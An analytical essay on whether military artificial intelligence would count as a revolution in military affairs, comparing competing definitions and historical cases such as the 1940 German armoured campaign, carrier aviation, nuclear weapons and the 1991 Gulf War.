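# How to judge whether artificial intelligence is a revolution in military power

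## What counts as a revolution in military affairs

A revolution in military affairs (RMA) is a change in the way armed forces fight that combines new technology with new methods and organisation, after which anyone who keeps to the earlier methods cannot compete. Historians and defence analysts use the term for episodes from the rise of the English longbow in the fourteenth century to the arrival of nuclear missiles in the twentieth. Since the 1970s they have argued over whether computers, sensors and precision-guided weapons amount to another, and artificial intelligence (AI) is the latest candidate. Much of the argument is about definitions, because the standard ones differ.

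### Where the idea came from

The historian Michael Roberts coined the term "military revolution" in 1956, according to the Modern War Institute's *On the Precipice of a New Era of Warfare*. Roberts was writing about early modern Europe, where armies adopted drilled lines of musketeers and grew much larger, forcing states to tax and administer on a new scale to pay for them. Geoffrey Parker later added fortresses to the account, because their new low, thick walls could hold out against cannon for months or years. Andrew Krepinevich's 1994 essay in The National Interest, *Cavalry to Computer*, contains the best-known definition of a military revolution. Krepinevich also credits Parker with the larger argument that the West became dominant between 1500 and 1800 by substituting ideas and organisation for sheer resources.

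In 2001 MacGregor Knox and Williamson Murray distinguished "military revolutions", upheavals that remake states and societies as well as their armies, from "revolutions in military affairs", which are smaller clusters of technological, tactical, doctrinal and organisational change within the armed forces. Most of the debate about AI concerns the smaller kind.

Defence planners got the idea of a revolution in military affairs from Soviet theorists, who had been discussing a third twentieth-century revolution since the mid-1970s (Watts 2011, *The Maturing Revolution in Military Affairs*). Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff until 1984, became the best-known advocate of the idea. American projects such as Assault Breaker, a 1970s scheme for hitting Soviet armour far behind the front, worried the theorists. They pictured a "reconnaissance-strike complex", a network of sensors,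 command posts and long-range weapons that could hit important targets across a whole theatre of war at nearly the same time. They expected automated detection and engagement early on, and robotics and lasers later.

Andrew Marshall read these writings at the Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon unit that compares the long-term military strength of the United States and its rivals. In the foreword to Krepinevich's *The Military-Technical Revolution* (2002), Marshall recalls that the Americans were laying the groundwork for the revolution while the Soviets theorised about it. Because Moscow seemed so concerned, his office also concluded that it would be useful to invest further and deepen that concern. In 1991 he asked Krepinevich, then a military assistant on his staff, to find out whether the Soviet theorists were right. Krepinevich's assessment, circulated in July 1992, found strong support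 for their view. The strategist Colin Gray writes in *Recognizing and Understanding Revolutionary Change in Warfare* (2006) that the idea had entered public debate by 1993.

By then the Pentagon was switching from "military-technical revolution" to "revolution in military affairs" because, Krepinevich explains, readers kept equating the first term with technology alone. He traces both phrases to Soviet writers, whereas the Office of Net Assessment's *Speculative Analysis of RMA Velocity* (2010) says Pentagon staff coined "revolution in military affairs" in the 1980s. Krepinevich is probably right, since his 1992 text already describes Soviet authors using the phrase from the late 1970s. Both accounts give the same reason for the switch, which matters more than who coined the phrase.

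### Three definitions

Krepinevich's 1994 definition has four elements. Technological change is the underlying advance, such as a neural network that can pick out a tank in a video feed. Systems development puts the advance into equipment in significant numbers, such as a fleet of drones carrying that network. Operational innovation is a new plan, or operational concept, for using the equipment with other forces to win a campaign. Organisational adaptation is the change in units and command arrangements that the plan requires. Krepinevich treats each element as necessary and none as sufficient. Together they must fundamentally alter the character and conduct of conflict by producing a dramatic gain in military effectiveness, "often an order of magnitude or greater" (tenfold or more).

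The tenfold figure is imprecise. Krepinevich says only that revolutions "often" reach it, and he does not say what unit to measure the gain in. He also holds that a revolution overturns the accepted measures of military effectiveness, so the measure an analyst would have used beforehand may no longer apply. An admiral who judged a fleet by its gun range and armour, for example, would have had trouble rating an aircraft carrier.

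*Past Revolutions, Future Transformations* (Hundley, 1999), a study for the research organisation RAND, defines a revolution in military affairs (RMA) by its effect on core competences rather than by the size of the gain. A core competence is a basic ability on which a military power's strength rests. The study describes an RMA as a "paradigm shift in the nature and conduct of military operations" that either makes a core competence of a dominant power obsolete or irrelevant, or creates a new core competence in a new dimension of warfare. The intercontinental missile did the latter by making it possible to destroy cities thousands of miles away. Under this definition, even an impressive technical advance is not an RMA if it does neither.

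Hundley considers a hypothetical case in which American aircraft stop an armoured division with precision weapons and no help from the army's own tanks. Success on one front against one opponent would not be enough to make tank fighting, the core competence of US armoured forces, irrelevant. The air force would have to be able to stop armoured divisions with confidence, in a wide variety of terrain that tanks can cross, and against enemy air defences.

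*The Revolution in War* (Vickers and Martinage, 2004), a study for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, emphasizes discontinuity, a break with the earlier trend rather than faster progress along it. The break has to be large enough to make existing means of fighting obsolete or reduce them to a subordinate role. A strict test of obsolescence would disqualify every historical case because, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Signs of a Revolution* pointed out in 1995, no revolution has made earlier weapons and forces completely obsolete.

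Vickers and Martinage describe military change in terms of warfare regimes, meaning which kind of force dominates on land, at sea or in the air. They held that a revolution built on precision weapons, stealth, unmanned systems, space and networks had been under way for nearly three decades by 2004, and they saw three ways it could go. The existing regime might continue. Rivals might turn disruptive capabilities such as information warfare against the leader, which they call a "revolution within the revolution". Or a successor revolution might bring a much greater break, such as a regime dominated by unmanned forces. This sets a high bar for AI, which would have to depart from a trend that already includes guided weapons and networked sensors.

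Hundley describes Krepinevich's definition as logically similar to his own, but the two differ on whether the tactics of American soldiers in the Revolutionary War of 1775–83 were revolutionary. These soldiers fired from behind cover, when convention had infantry forming up in the open. Hundley counts this as a revolutionary change in land combat and notes that the weapons were the same as before. It cannot be a military revolution under Krepinevich's definition, which requires new technology. It would also fail Vickers and Martinage's test, because armies kept fighting in lines. The example is doubtful even on Hundley's terms, because he illustrates the standard pattern of land battle in the Napoleonic Wars, a generation later, with infantry manoeuvring in orderly formations in the open.

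If the two definitions disagree about AI, it is more likely to meet Krepinevich's than Hundley's. Software that let a strong air force find and strike ten times as many targets a day, with new procedures and new units to match, could well meet Krepinevich's definition. But Hundley lists finding vehicles from the air and hitting them with precision weapons as an existing core competence of the US Air Force, so on his definition the software would only make a dominant power better at what it already did best. It would become an RMA if it also made another dominant force's core competence worthless, such as the ability of armies to move armour at all. Analysts who agree on every fact about such software could therefore disagree about whether it is an RMA because they use different definitions.

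### Character, nature and the freezing point

Krepinevich writes of the "character" of conflict, which military theorists distinguish from the "nature" of war. Character is how people fight, including their weapons, tactics, organisation and tempo. The nature of war is organised violence for political ends, and most theorists, following the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz, hold that it does not change. A general in 1916 fought very differently from one in 1991, but both were trying to force a political outcome on an unwilling opponent. An RMA is a change in the character of conflict. Writers on the subject are careless about this distinction, and both Hundley and Krepinevich's 1992 assessment refer to changes in the "nature" of warfare or operations when they are describing changes in character.

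Some people mean literally that AI will change the nature of war, not only how it is fought. Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, said he was starting to believe this of autonomous and unmanned systems. That is a bigger claim than an RMA, and evidence of better drones or faster strikes hardly supports it. Someone would have to show that machines had weakened the link between violence and political purpose, for instance by continuing a war that no government still wanted.

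Krepinevich compares a change in the character of war to water freezing. Water cools gradually but stays liquid until it reaches 32 degrees Fahrenheit. Similarly, he argues, technical advances and military innovations accumulate until, at some critical point, the accepted ideas about how to fight and how to measure strength stop working. The build-up can be slow. By his reckoning, navies took roughly half a century to move from wood and sail to the steel, turbine-driven battleship, while nuclear weapons, ballistic missiles and the accompanying doctrine and organisations took about fifteen years. The word "revolution" therefore refers to the size of the change, much as in "industrial revolution", the comparison the Office of Net Assessment report uses.

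Gradual, unexciting improvement in AI could come before a revolution, but it could also continue without ever producing one, so it isn't evidence either way. Hundley thinks there have probably been as many failed RMAs as successful ones, with the nuclear-powered military aircraft among the failures.

The comparison also has a weakness, because a thermometer shows how far water is from freezing, but nobody knows the equivalent temperature for war. In January 1991, with the air campaign against Iraq under way, Marshall and Krepinevich were discussing how they might recognise a new form of "blitzkrieg" if they saw one. Paul Mitchell repeats a stronger objection from Gray, who sees an RMA as an interpretation that people place on events, without a time and place that anyone could verify objectively. This is a good objection to anyone who claims to have identified the moment of change. It applies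 less to narrower questions, such as whether a particular core competence still works or whether an army has reorganised, which an observer can check during a war. Marshall himself preferred to speak of a hypothesis about major change over the following couple of decades, and claims about AI also seem best treated as hypotheses.

### What "AI" covers

A hypothesis needs a definite subject, and "military AI" is not one. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, go through the systems that armed forces have or may soon have and urge people to name the particular system they mean. With cyber operations added, their list comes to roughly this:

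- Decision support: software that sorts data and proposes targets or plans to the people who decide. Palantir's MetaConstellation, for example, combines satellite images, radar, acoustic sensors and social media posts, uses machine learning to detect and track objects in them, and lets an operator ask questions in plain English.
- Guidance and autonomy in weapons. At the modest end, software steers a weapon over the last stretch to its target, which helps if the radio link to the operator fails. Further along come weapons that run a whole engagement without a human controller, and software that co-ordinates a swarm of them.
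- Cyber operations: finding and exploiting weaknesses in an opponent's computer networks, or protecting one's own.
- Planning, logistics and administration, from supply and mission support to the development of new tactics and the office work of a very large bureaucracy.

These systems fail in different ways. The usual worry about decision support is its effect on the people who use it. Wood and colleagues list automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's recommendation too readily, along with harm to civilians and damage to commanders' strategic thinking. A drone that steers itself over the last few hundred metres is not advising a commander, and its problems are smoke, decoys and poor cameras. Proof that such guidance raises a drone's hit rate therefore doesn't show whether a longer list of targets wins campaigns, and a scandal over a bad target list isn't evidence that the guidance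 fails.

Different uses of AI could become revolutionary in different ways. Cyber attack is a candidate for what Hundley calls a new dimension of warfare. His condition is that one side inflict enough strategic damage through cyberspace to significantly alter the course of a conflict, which nobody had done when he wrote in 1999. Logistics could also qualify, since Hundley counts the railway as a revolution in strategic mobility, first demonstrated when France moved 250,000 men to northern Italy in 1859. Paul Scharre, whom Wood and colleagues quote, calls AI "a general-purpose enabling technology" and groups it with electricity and the internal combustion engine, as opposed to discrete inventions such as railways or aeroplanes. Few historians would ask whether the combustion engine itself was a military revolution, but they do ask this about the tank, the truck and the bomber, and their answers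 differ for each.

Judging each use of AI separately can miss a revolution, because technology-driven RMAs usually come from combinations, as Hundley stresses. Krepinevich expected in 1992 that the key breakthrough would come when armed forces joined the networks that find targets to the networks of weapons that strike them. The German armoured breakthroughs of 1940 needed the tank, the two-way radio and the dive bomber together, and an analyst who examined the three separately in 1938 could have judged each accurately and still failed to foresee the breakthroughs. But German officers had to devise the combination and build units around it, and other armies with the same equipment did not. Whether any armed force has joined its AI systems into a single new way of fighting is therefore a separate question of fact, which cannot be settled by good results from the individual systems.

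## Tanks, aircraft carriers and nuclear weapons: what past revolutions had in common

Writers on revolutions in military affairs often discuss three twentieth-century cases: the German armoured campaign against France in 1940, the aircraft carriers of the American and Japanese navies, and nuclear weapons. Several countries had tanks and carriers, but only some worked out how to use them well. With nuclear weapons, most of the change came from the device itself.

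### The German campaign of 1940

The British invented the tank and first used it in battle on the Somme in September 1916. Hundley relates that ten years later, in manoeuvres on Salisbury Plain, a British armoured force pushed 25 miles through the defending side with German observers present. The Germans were well behind then because the Treaty of Versailles forbade them to own tanks. According to Murray and O'Leary's *Military Transformation and Legacy Forces* (2002), the German army made Heinz Guderian its staff officer for armoured warfare in 1926 and then sent him to Sweden, where he saw a tank for the first time.

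The German army still had no lead in equipment when it attacked in May 1940. Krepinevich, in The National Interest, calls the two sides' armoured forces roughly equal in size and quality, which if anything overstates German strength. Murray and O'Leary count 2,439 German tanks against about 3,200 French and 310 British ones. About 1,480 of the German tanks were light Mark Is and Mark IIs, which were already obsolete when serial production began in 1934, and the Mark I carried only machine guns. The best 674 French tanks were better in most respects than any German tank.

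Besides combining tanks, radios and dive bombers, Germany created a new formation to use them together, the panzer division, which had its own motorised infantry. German officers worked out much of this on paper first. Their 1933 combat manual gave armoured vehicles a key role in exploiting a breakthrough, when the army had no tanks. In spring 1935 General Ludwig Beck, the chief of staff, ran a planning exercise for a panzer corps before any panzer division existed. The army formed its first three panzer divisions later that year and had ten by May 1940.

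The French and German armies differed less in whether they grouped their tanks than in how they meant to use the groups. France formed its first light mechanised division in 1935, the same year as the first panzer divisions, and began fielding armoured divisions in September 1939 (Conetta 2006, *We Can See Clearly Now*). The French designed the armoured divisions to support infantry, however, and had no plan for sending them deep into the enemy's rear. Hundley's claim that the French spread their tanks more or less evenly through the army is too simple.

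The German plan depended on the French expecting the main attack in the Low Countries. One army group, mostly infantry with horse-drawn equipment, attacked there while seven panzer divisions drove through the wooded hills of the Ardennes and reached the river Meuse on the evening of 12 May. Their infantry crossed the next day, and some of the leading companies lost between half and 70 per cent of their men. The tanks followed once engineers had finished the bridges, about fifteen hours after the first crossing. Guderian reached the Channel on 20 May, trapping the best French divisions and the British Expeditionary Force, and France fell within six weeks of the first attack.

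Panzer divisions made up less than 8 per cent of the German army's divisions. Murray and O'Leary conclude that a small transformed part of an army can multiply the strength of the unchanged majority. They cite the Meuse crossing, where they say the new formations depended on "legacy forces". The crossing is weaker evidence than the attack in the north, because the infantry who crossed belonged to the panzer divisions, although their tactics dated from 1918. In the north, ordinary marching divisions did most to hold French attention.

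German generals were slow to see the value of their tank forces. After one exercise Gerd von Rundstedt, who later commanded the thrust through the Ardennes, told Guderian that it was all nonsense. According to Murray and O'Leary, most senior officers were not convinced until the Polish campaign of September 1939. Hundley finds that generals in the German high command still had doubts until Guderian broke through at Sedan, and that some generals on all three sides had doubts for days after he reached the sea.

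Historians also dispute whether Germany planned a revolution at all. Frieser (2022), in *Blitzkrieg-Legende*, a standard German study first published in 1995, argues that German leaders expected battles lasting years, as in the First World War, and had arranged the economy accordingly. The English edition, *The Blitzkrieg Legend* (2013), presents both armies as solid and both campaign plans as sound. Black (2006), in *The RMA Examined*, likewise holds that the Germans were not really preparing for blitzkrieg and learned from the Polish campaign what a war of manoeuvre could achieve. The preface to Frieser's book, quoted in Quarterly Review's *Victory in the West 1940 Accident or Design*, credits the attack's momentum to Guderian's breakout from Sedan, which he made on his own initiative and against the orders of the chief of staff, Franz Halder.

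Luck helped the Germans in other ways. Conetta notes that they adopted their bold plan only after a more cautious one had fallen into Belgian hands and Hitler had intervened. The French had sent most of their mobile divisions into Belgium and the Netherlands, and Conetta thinks a stronger reserve might have spoiled the attack. In June a French infantry division south of Amiens, with almost no tanks or air support but well-prepared positions, held up three reinforced German divisions, two of them panzer divisions, for two days.

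These objections weaken the claim that the revolution was planned more than the claim that land warfare changed. Neither Krepinevich's definition nor Hundley's requires that anyone intended the result. The Soviet, British and American armies all adopted the German method within a few years, which they would hardly have done if 1940 had been a fluke. But the speed of the French collapse is a poor measure of the method's value, because French deployments and German luck also contributed to it. Murray and Knox (2015), in *May 1940*, place the campaign in a longer history, describing the Second World War as resuming the military revolution of 1914–18.

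### Carrier aviation

Britain had a head start at sea too. On Christmas Day 1914, seven seaplanes from three converted ships raided a German airship base, and at the end of the war the Royal Navy had nearly a dozen carriers of various kinds when no other navy had any. By 1939, though, a first-line British carrier held only 24 to 30 aircraft, compared with 80 to 100 on an American or Japanese one.

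Hundley attributes most of the gap to how crews handled aircraft on deck, although the British ships were also somewhat smaller. American and Japanese crews parked, refuelled and rearmed many of their aircraft on the flight deck, while British crews did all of this in the hangar below. A carrier's striking power depended on how many aircraft it could launch at once and how soon it could launch them again, and using the flight deck this way improved both. Someone comparing the three navies in the 1930s by number of carriers or years of experience would have missed this difference.

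Carriers allowed fleets to fight at distances of 100 to 200 miles, while the best naval guns reached a little over 20. In the Battle of the Coral Sea in 1942, the opposing carrier forces fought without coming within gun range of each other. Navies also changed their organisation by forming carrier task forces, groups of ships built around the carrier and its aircraft instead of a line of battleships. Krepinevich attributes part of the American and Japanese success to focus, since each navy expected to fight the other in the Pacific, while the British had to prepare for a European war, for small wars in the empire and for Japan. Money was not decisive, at least early on, as Japan built a first-rate naval air force with less than a fifth of America's national product.

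The US Navy began experimenting with aircraft in 1910, so the change took about thirty years. For most of that time, its leaders did not see the carrier as the future of the fleet. Black observes that pre-war navies, especially Japan's, wanted carriers as a subordinate part of fleets built around battleships. Many American admirals doubted the power of carrier aviation until the Battle of Midway in June 1942.

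After Midway, the US Navy cancelled its planned *Montana* class of battleships and limited itself to the four ships of the *Missouri*'s class then under construction, as *A Strategist's Guide to Disruptive Innovation* (Wirtz, 2023) recounts. This is unusually good evidence of a revolution, because the battleship admirals had dominated the service and gave something up by cancelling the ships. Hundley finds that dominant powers rarely bring about revolutions. The US Navy, one of the two leading battleship powers after the First World War, is among the few exceptions he knows of.

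### Nuclear weapons

In the 1920s and 1930s, airmen developed the idea of winning a war by bombing the enemy's homeland, but the aircraft and explosives of the time could not achieve what the airmen promised. Nuclear weapons supplied the missing destructive power. The intercontinental missile then combined a long-range rocket, a lightweight fusion warhead and inertial guidance (steering by measuring the missile's own motion), which made an attack on an enemy's cities almost impossible to stop. The operational idea came before the technology it needed, whereas the machine gun had a workable design decades before most European armies knew how to use it effectively.

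The United States was the only country with the bomb for four years, until the Soviet test of 1949. The Soviet Union then built a nuclear force that rivalled the American one, although its economy was much smaller and it had to rebuild after the German invasion. Both countries created new organisations to deliver nuclear weapons, such as Strategic Air Command and the nuclear submarine force in the United States and the Strategic Rocket Forces in the Soviet Union. Wirtz puts more weight on the change in these armed forces' main job, from fighting a major war to deterring one.

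Nuclear weapons were recognized as revolutionary at once. Krepinevich writes that the shift was so radical that it convinced nearly all observers that the character of warfare was changing fundamentally. Hardly anyone outside the Manhattan Project had seen it coming. Hundley knows of only two candidates for a twentieth-century military revolution that arrived without visible public signals, the atomic bomb and the stealth aircraft. Tanks and aircraft carriers, by contrast, were openly debated for years beforehand, and doubts about them lasted until the decisive battle.

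Krepinevich uses nuclear weapons to show that armed forces can accept a revolution without a war to confirm it. His other example, the change from wooden sailing ships to steel battleships, supports the point better, because the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki clearly demonstrated the power of nuclear weapons in war. Murray, in *Thoughts on RMAs and the Rise of the West*, believes that demonstration undoubtedly kept the superpowers from a third world war. No two nuclear-armed states have fought a nuclear war, however, so theories of how to fight one remain untested.

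Patrick (1994), in *Reflections on the Revolution in Military Affairs*, says that no technological leap has decided a major war in modern times. Germany's jets and ballistic missiles did not save Hitler, and he argues that the volume of American war production did more than the bomb to guarantee Japan's defeat. Even if he is right about Japan, a weapon can transform warfare without deciding the war in which it first appears. Wirtz quotes a more useful warning from Colin Gray, who wrote that over a century of excited claims for new weapons, none had held up for long, "with the possible striking exception of nuclear weapons". If Gray is right, the bomb is a poor model for judging a new technology because it is an exception.

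### How long the changes took

The dates below are mostly Hundley's, set beside Krepinevich's two estimates for the steel battleship and for nuclear forces as a whole.

| Change | Counted from | Counted to | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| English longbow | Civil wars in Britain | Crécy, 1346 | Almost a century |
| Wood and sail to steel battleships | Mid-nineteenth century | The dreadnoughts of the 1900s | Roughly 50 years |
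| Machine gun in European war | Main technical work complete, 1870s | September 1914 | Some 40 years |
| American carrier aviation | First experiments, 1910 | Eve of the Second World War | Almost 30 years |
| German armoured warfare | First experiments, early 1920s | 1939–40 | Almost 20 years |
| Nuclear weapons, missiles and doctrine | First weapons | Mature missile forces | Roughly 15 years |
| Atomic bomb alone | Start of development | Use in 1945 | 4 years |

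Most modern revolutions took between fifteen and fifty years, but the figure depends heavily on where the count begins. German armoured warfare took nearly two decades counting from the first experiments, but only five years from the first panzer divisions. Nuclear weapons took four years if one counts only the bomb, and fifteen if one includes the forces built around it. For a new technology, it is probably fairest to count from the first usable device to a force that knows how to fight with it. Krepinevich adds that the pace depends on how hard the major powers are competing.

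Armed forces have seldom waited for a complete set of new equipment or discarded their old equipment because of a theory alone. In most of Hundley's cases, they added new units to the existing force and began replacing older parts only after the new units had proved themselves in battle. The Germans were still some way from finishing this replacement in June 1941, when they invaded the Soviet Union with a tank force that was more than half obsolete.

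Established forces have often seen a change happen and failed to respond. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, the British side killed 11,000 men, mostly with six Maxim machine guns, and lost 48 of its own. The British army still developed no doctrine for using the gun in Europe, because its officers associated it with colonial campaigns and thought it unfit for regular war. Its leaders later rejected an army centred on tanks because it would have upset the traditional regiments. J.F.C. Fuller and Basil Liddell Hart, who advocated the idea, may have hardened the opposition by arguing so stridently. After the losses of 1914–18, French commanders could not imagine a successful war unless it was mainly defensive.

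Conetta thinks this kind of history is unfair to the people who hesitated. By 1940 the French economy was about a third the size of Germany's, and France expected to fight the opening battles on its own soil, where prepared positions would help it. Charles de Gaulle, the best-known French advocate of armour, had a rival plan for divisions with almost twice as many tanks as the panzer divisions that attacked France. Conetta thinks these divisions would have been unwieldy and too few, so de Gaulle was right about the importance of armour but probably wrong about how to organise it. The French had reasons for their choices, but these do not excuse their failure to use the eight months after the invasion of Poland.

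### The trouble with a list of successes

Historians agree that revolutions in warfare have happened but, according to Patrick, agree on very little else. Krepinevich finds as many as ten since the fourteenth century. Murray counts five of the larger, society-wide kind, such as the rise of the nation state. Hundley treats armoured warfare and carrier aviation as two revolutions, while Krepinevich groups both with strategic bombing and amphibious landings in a single interwar revolution. Wirtz regards nuclear weapons as the generally accepted case, and armoured warfare and carrier aviation as candidates. Black complains that definitions differ so much on a military revolution's duration, content and impact that it becomes something "always occurring and always incomplete".

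This disagreement limits the use of averages. An estimate such as "revolutions take about thirty years" depends on which events are counted, and a list of slow, broad changes will give a longer figure than a list of inventions. The disagreement matters less when comparing particular cases, because their dates and numbers stay the same whatever the events are called.

Choosing cases by their success is a more serious problem. Hundley guesses at the number of failures but gives only examples, including the electromagnetic gun, high-energy laser weapons and the nuclear-powered aircraft, rather than a count. A weapon that seems to have failed may also succeed later. Hundley left the question of lasers open in 1999, and an observer in 1900 could reasonably have concluded that the machine gun had made little difference to European war.

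Histories that leave out the failures can make ordinary features of any new idea look like signs of a revolution. If senior officers had doubted nine in ten of the innovations that succeeded and nine in ten of those that failed, their doubts would not help an observer predict which would succeed. Yet a book about the successes would be full of generals who were wrong. The same applies to long development times and passionate advocates, which failed projects have too. Conetta similarly complains that once a war has vindicated an idea, writers treat the victory as a reward for vision, when the war was the first real test of a guess.

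Such histories leave out cases like the French air force of the 1930s. Its leaders were committed to the revolutionary idea of strategic bombing and resisted demands to support the army. Governments alternated between backing strategic bombing and backing army support, purges and reorganisation removed more than half of the officers, and new aircraft sat in crates because the service could not absorb them. France had more modern aircraft worldwide than Germany deployed in the west, but the Allies together flew only 1,610 combat aircraft in that theatre against Germany's 3,270. Conetta attributes the service's failure more to the turmoil of the revolution in air power than to having missed it.

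### What can still be inferred

Comparisons between countries with the same technology largely avoid the problem. France and Germany both had tanks, aircraft and radios in 1940, and Britain, Japan and the United States all had carriers in 1939. Their equipment differed much less than their results, so having the equipment cannot explain the difference in results. Plans, organisation and training explain much of it, and strategy and luck explain some of the rest. Nuclear weapons are the exception, because any state that could build and deliver them gained most of their effect.

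The dates support a weaker, mostly negative conclusion. If military AI develops at the pace of the tank or the carrier, armed forces could use it for ten years or more and still look much as they did before. The US Navy was in that position with carriers in the 1920s, but the similarity would be no reason to expect a victory like Midway. Supporters of the nuclear-powered aircraft, which never entered service, could also have asked for more time.

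Opinion inside the armed forces is a poor guide to whether a new weapon or method is revolutionary, whether that opinion is enthusiastic or sceptical. What armed forces do after a war is better evidence, especially when rivals copy a method at great expense or a service cancels ships that its own leaders had wanted. But this evidence comes late, and earlier evidence is hard to interpret. After September 1939, analysts could study how panzer divisions had broken Polish resistance within days, but many discounted the campaign because Poland was weaker than Germany. Discounting such victories is usually sensible, since a strong army can beat a much weaker one with almost any method, but in this case it misled them.

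## The Gulf War, the predictions of the 1990s and five tests

Many analysts saw the one-sided victory in the Gulf War of 1991 as the start of a new era, a conclusion few had drawn from the Polish campaign. Iraq had occupied Kuwait in August 1990. An American-led coalition began bombing Iraqi forces on 17 January 1991, attacked on the ground on 24 February and stopped four days later. Stephen Biddle's article *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), in the journal International Security, counts 240 dead among 795,000 coalition troops. That loss rate was less than a tenth of Israel's in the Six-Day War of 1967 and less than a twentieth of Germany's in Poland or France.

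The most accurate published estimate of coalition casualties was three times too high, most were more than ten times too high, and some official projections were reportedly more than 200 times too high. Biddle attributes the war's influence to this surprise. He later wrote that if the coalition had only matched Israel's losses of 24 years earlier, few people would have spoken of a revolution.

New technology was the obvious explanation for the coalition's victory. Its forces had used stealth aircraft, guided bombs, satellite navigation and night sights, and their success seemed to prove the Soviet theorists right. Tomes (2004), in *Military Innovation and the Origins of the American Revolution in Military Affairs*, traces these capabilities to the 1970s and 1980s. He thinks people called them revolutionary partly because they debuted just as the global military balance was shifting. By 1994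 at least five Pentagon task forces were studying revolutions in military affairs. American generals also presented the war as a glimpse of the future, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *A Less than Splendid Little War*, although the lessons Colin Powell and his colleagues wrote down began with clear objectives rather than technology.

### What the advocates predicted

Admiral William Owens, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the second most senior American officer, made the boldest forecast. In *The Emerging U.S. System-of-Systems*, Owens (1996) sorted American programmes into sensors, command networks that turn what the sensors detect into orders, and precise weapons that carry out the orders. He complained that budget planners looked at each programme alone and missed what the programmes would do together. He predicted that they would form a "system of systems" and give commanders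 "dominant battle space knowledge", which included automatic recognition of targets and knowledge of the enemy's plans. American forces would strike, see the effect and strike again before the opponent had decided how to respond. The forces could also be smaller and "far sharper". Owens wrote that the revolution was "inevitable" and that only its speed was in question.

Owens answered the main objections in the same paper. He accepted that opponents would adapt and that earlier revolutions had given only a temporary edge, but he expected the new forces to learn faster than their enemies. He answered the charge that the system suited only open desert and an inept enemy by arguing that it would still detect more in a jungle or in downtown Mogadishu than existing forces could. He also did not promise omniscience, because a side needs only to be less confused than its opponent. Each answer is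 sensible, but together they leave hardly any outcome that would have proved him wrong. His claim about redundancy was easier to prove wrong, since he thought the system had so much of it that an opponent would be "impotent before he could defend against" it.

Other forecasts were similar. Mahnken (1995), in *War in the Information Age*, expected information technology to bring wars of paralysis and shock rather than attrition over the next few decades. Casper and colleagues (1996) were unusual in naming a date. They wrote that in 15 to 20 years American forces would be able to rely less on destruction, for instance by cutting off an enemy's electricity or communications.

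In January 1998 Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka gave the idea its lasting name, "network-centric warfare". According to *An Emerging Military Response to the Information Age*, networks let a force gather and share information better than its opponent. Commanders at every level then have the same picture and can act on it quickly. Scattered units can also use it to co-ordinate with each other without waiting for instructions, which the advocates called self-synchronisation. They took their idea of victory, "lockout", from business. A networked force would shut off an enemy's options just as VHS cassettes had shut the rival Betamax format out of the market. Hammes, a US Marine colonel, replied in *War Isn't A Rational Business*, where he reads this as a promise of total dominance, in which the enemy has no choice but to submit. The main objection, reflected in his title, is that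 an enemy may go on fighting after losing its army, even though a company usually leaves a market it has lost.

By 2001 the Pentagon's preferred word was "transformation". Donald Rumsfeld, secretary of defense from 2001 to 2006, made it his programme and put Cebrowski in charge of a new Office of Force Transformation. Tomes finds that during the 1990s talk of a revolution outpaced changes in organisation, operational concepts and the use of information technology. The new vocabulary was no more exact. Lexington Institute's *The Challenge and Promise of Network-Centric Warfare* describes both "transformation" and "network-centric" as terms broad enough to be abused.

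### What came true

Precision strike did become normal. Guided weapons were less than a tenth of the munitions coalition aircraft dropped in 1991 and about two-thirds in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The links between sensors and weapons also improved. In Afghanistan in late 2001, small teams of American special forces directed guided bombs onto Taliban positions for local allies, who took Kabul about five weeks after the bombing began. Owens asked that year whether the United States should have gone further, with a large "information umbrella" of satellites and unmanned aircraft over mobile forces from all the services. In 2003 American troops reached central Baghdad three weeks after the invasion began.

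Neither victory lasted. American troops fought insurgents in Iraq until 2011, and they were still in Afghanistan in August 2021 when the Taliban retook Kabul. Rumsfeld's Pentagon also misjudged how many soldiers it needed. In February 2003 General Eric Shinseki, the army's chief of staff, told senators that occupying Iraq would take several hundred thousand, and Rumsfeld and his deputy publicly rejected the estimate. Better sensors did not lift the fog of war, Clausewitz's term for the uncertainty in which commanders act, because insurgents looked like civilians until they attacked. The insurgents were not impotent either, and they adapted for years.

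There were warnings in the 1990s. Marine Lieutenant General Paul Van Riper remarked drily that "We had information dominance in Somalia", where American forces had located and destroyed only about 2 of the 60 mortars that fired on them in Mogadishu. Soon after the 1998 article, Thomas Barnett of the Naval War College asked how network-centric warfare would fare against a near-equal opponent. According to AFCEA, an American association for military communications, the Iraq war did not provide a good answer. Lacquement (2020), in *The Gulf War 30 Years Later*, argues that the success of 1991 bred hubris and led the armed forces to neglect irregular war.

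The new methods worked in battles between armies, and the forecasts can be partly defended as being about such battles. But Owens had claimed that his system applied "across the full spectrum of conflict". Cebrowski, introducing the Office of Force Transformation's *The Implementation of Network-Centric Warfare* in January 2005, still called the recent progress evident in Afghanistan and Iraq "most encouraging". He may have been right that the networks had improved, but by then the Iraqi insurgency had been growing for more than a year.

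### Why so few coalition soldiers died

Biddle asked why the coalition's losses were so low, rather than why it won. Some analysts credited American technology and others Iraqi weakness, but he thought neither could explain losses that low.

The bombing had left Iraq with about 2,000 tanks and 2,100 other armoured vehicles. Iraq's best troops, the Republican Guard, had lost less than 24 per cent of their tanks. Many of the conscripts at the border surrendered, but the divisions that fought back had at least 600 tanks and 600 other armoured vehicles. By comparison, the German army in Normandy had fewer than 500 tanks in July 1944. The quality of American tanks did not explain the result, because Marine divisions with 1960s-era models lost fewer tanks than the army did with its newest ones. Iraqi incompetence alone did not explain it either. Biddle judged that Israel in 1967 and Britain against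 the Italians in North Africa had similar advantages in skill, yet their loss rates were at least ten times higher.

He argued that the skill gap and the new technology multiplied each other's effects. His main example is a battle on 26 February, when an American cavalry regiment fought a Republican Guard brigade in a sandstorm near a map line called 73 Easting. One troop of nine tanks and twelve Bradleys (lightly armoured fighting vehicles) destroyed 37 Iraqi tanks and 32 other armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes. Over the whole battle the Iraqis lost 113 armoured vehicles, while Iraqi fire destroyed one Bradley and killed one American.

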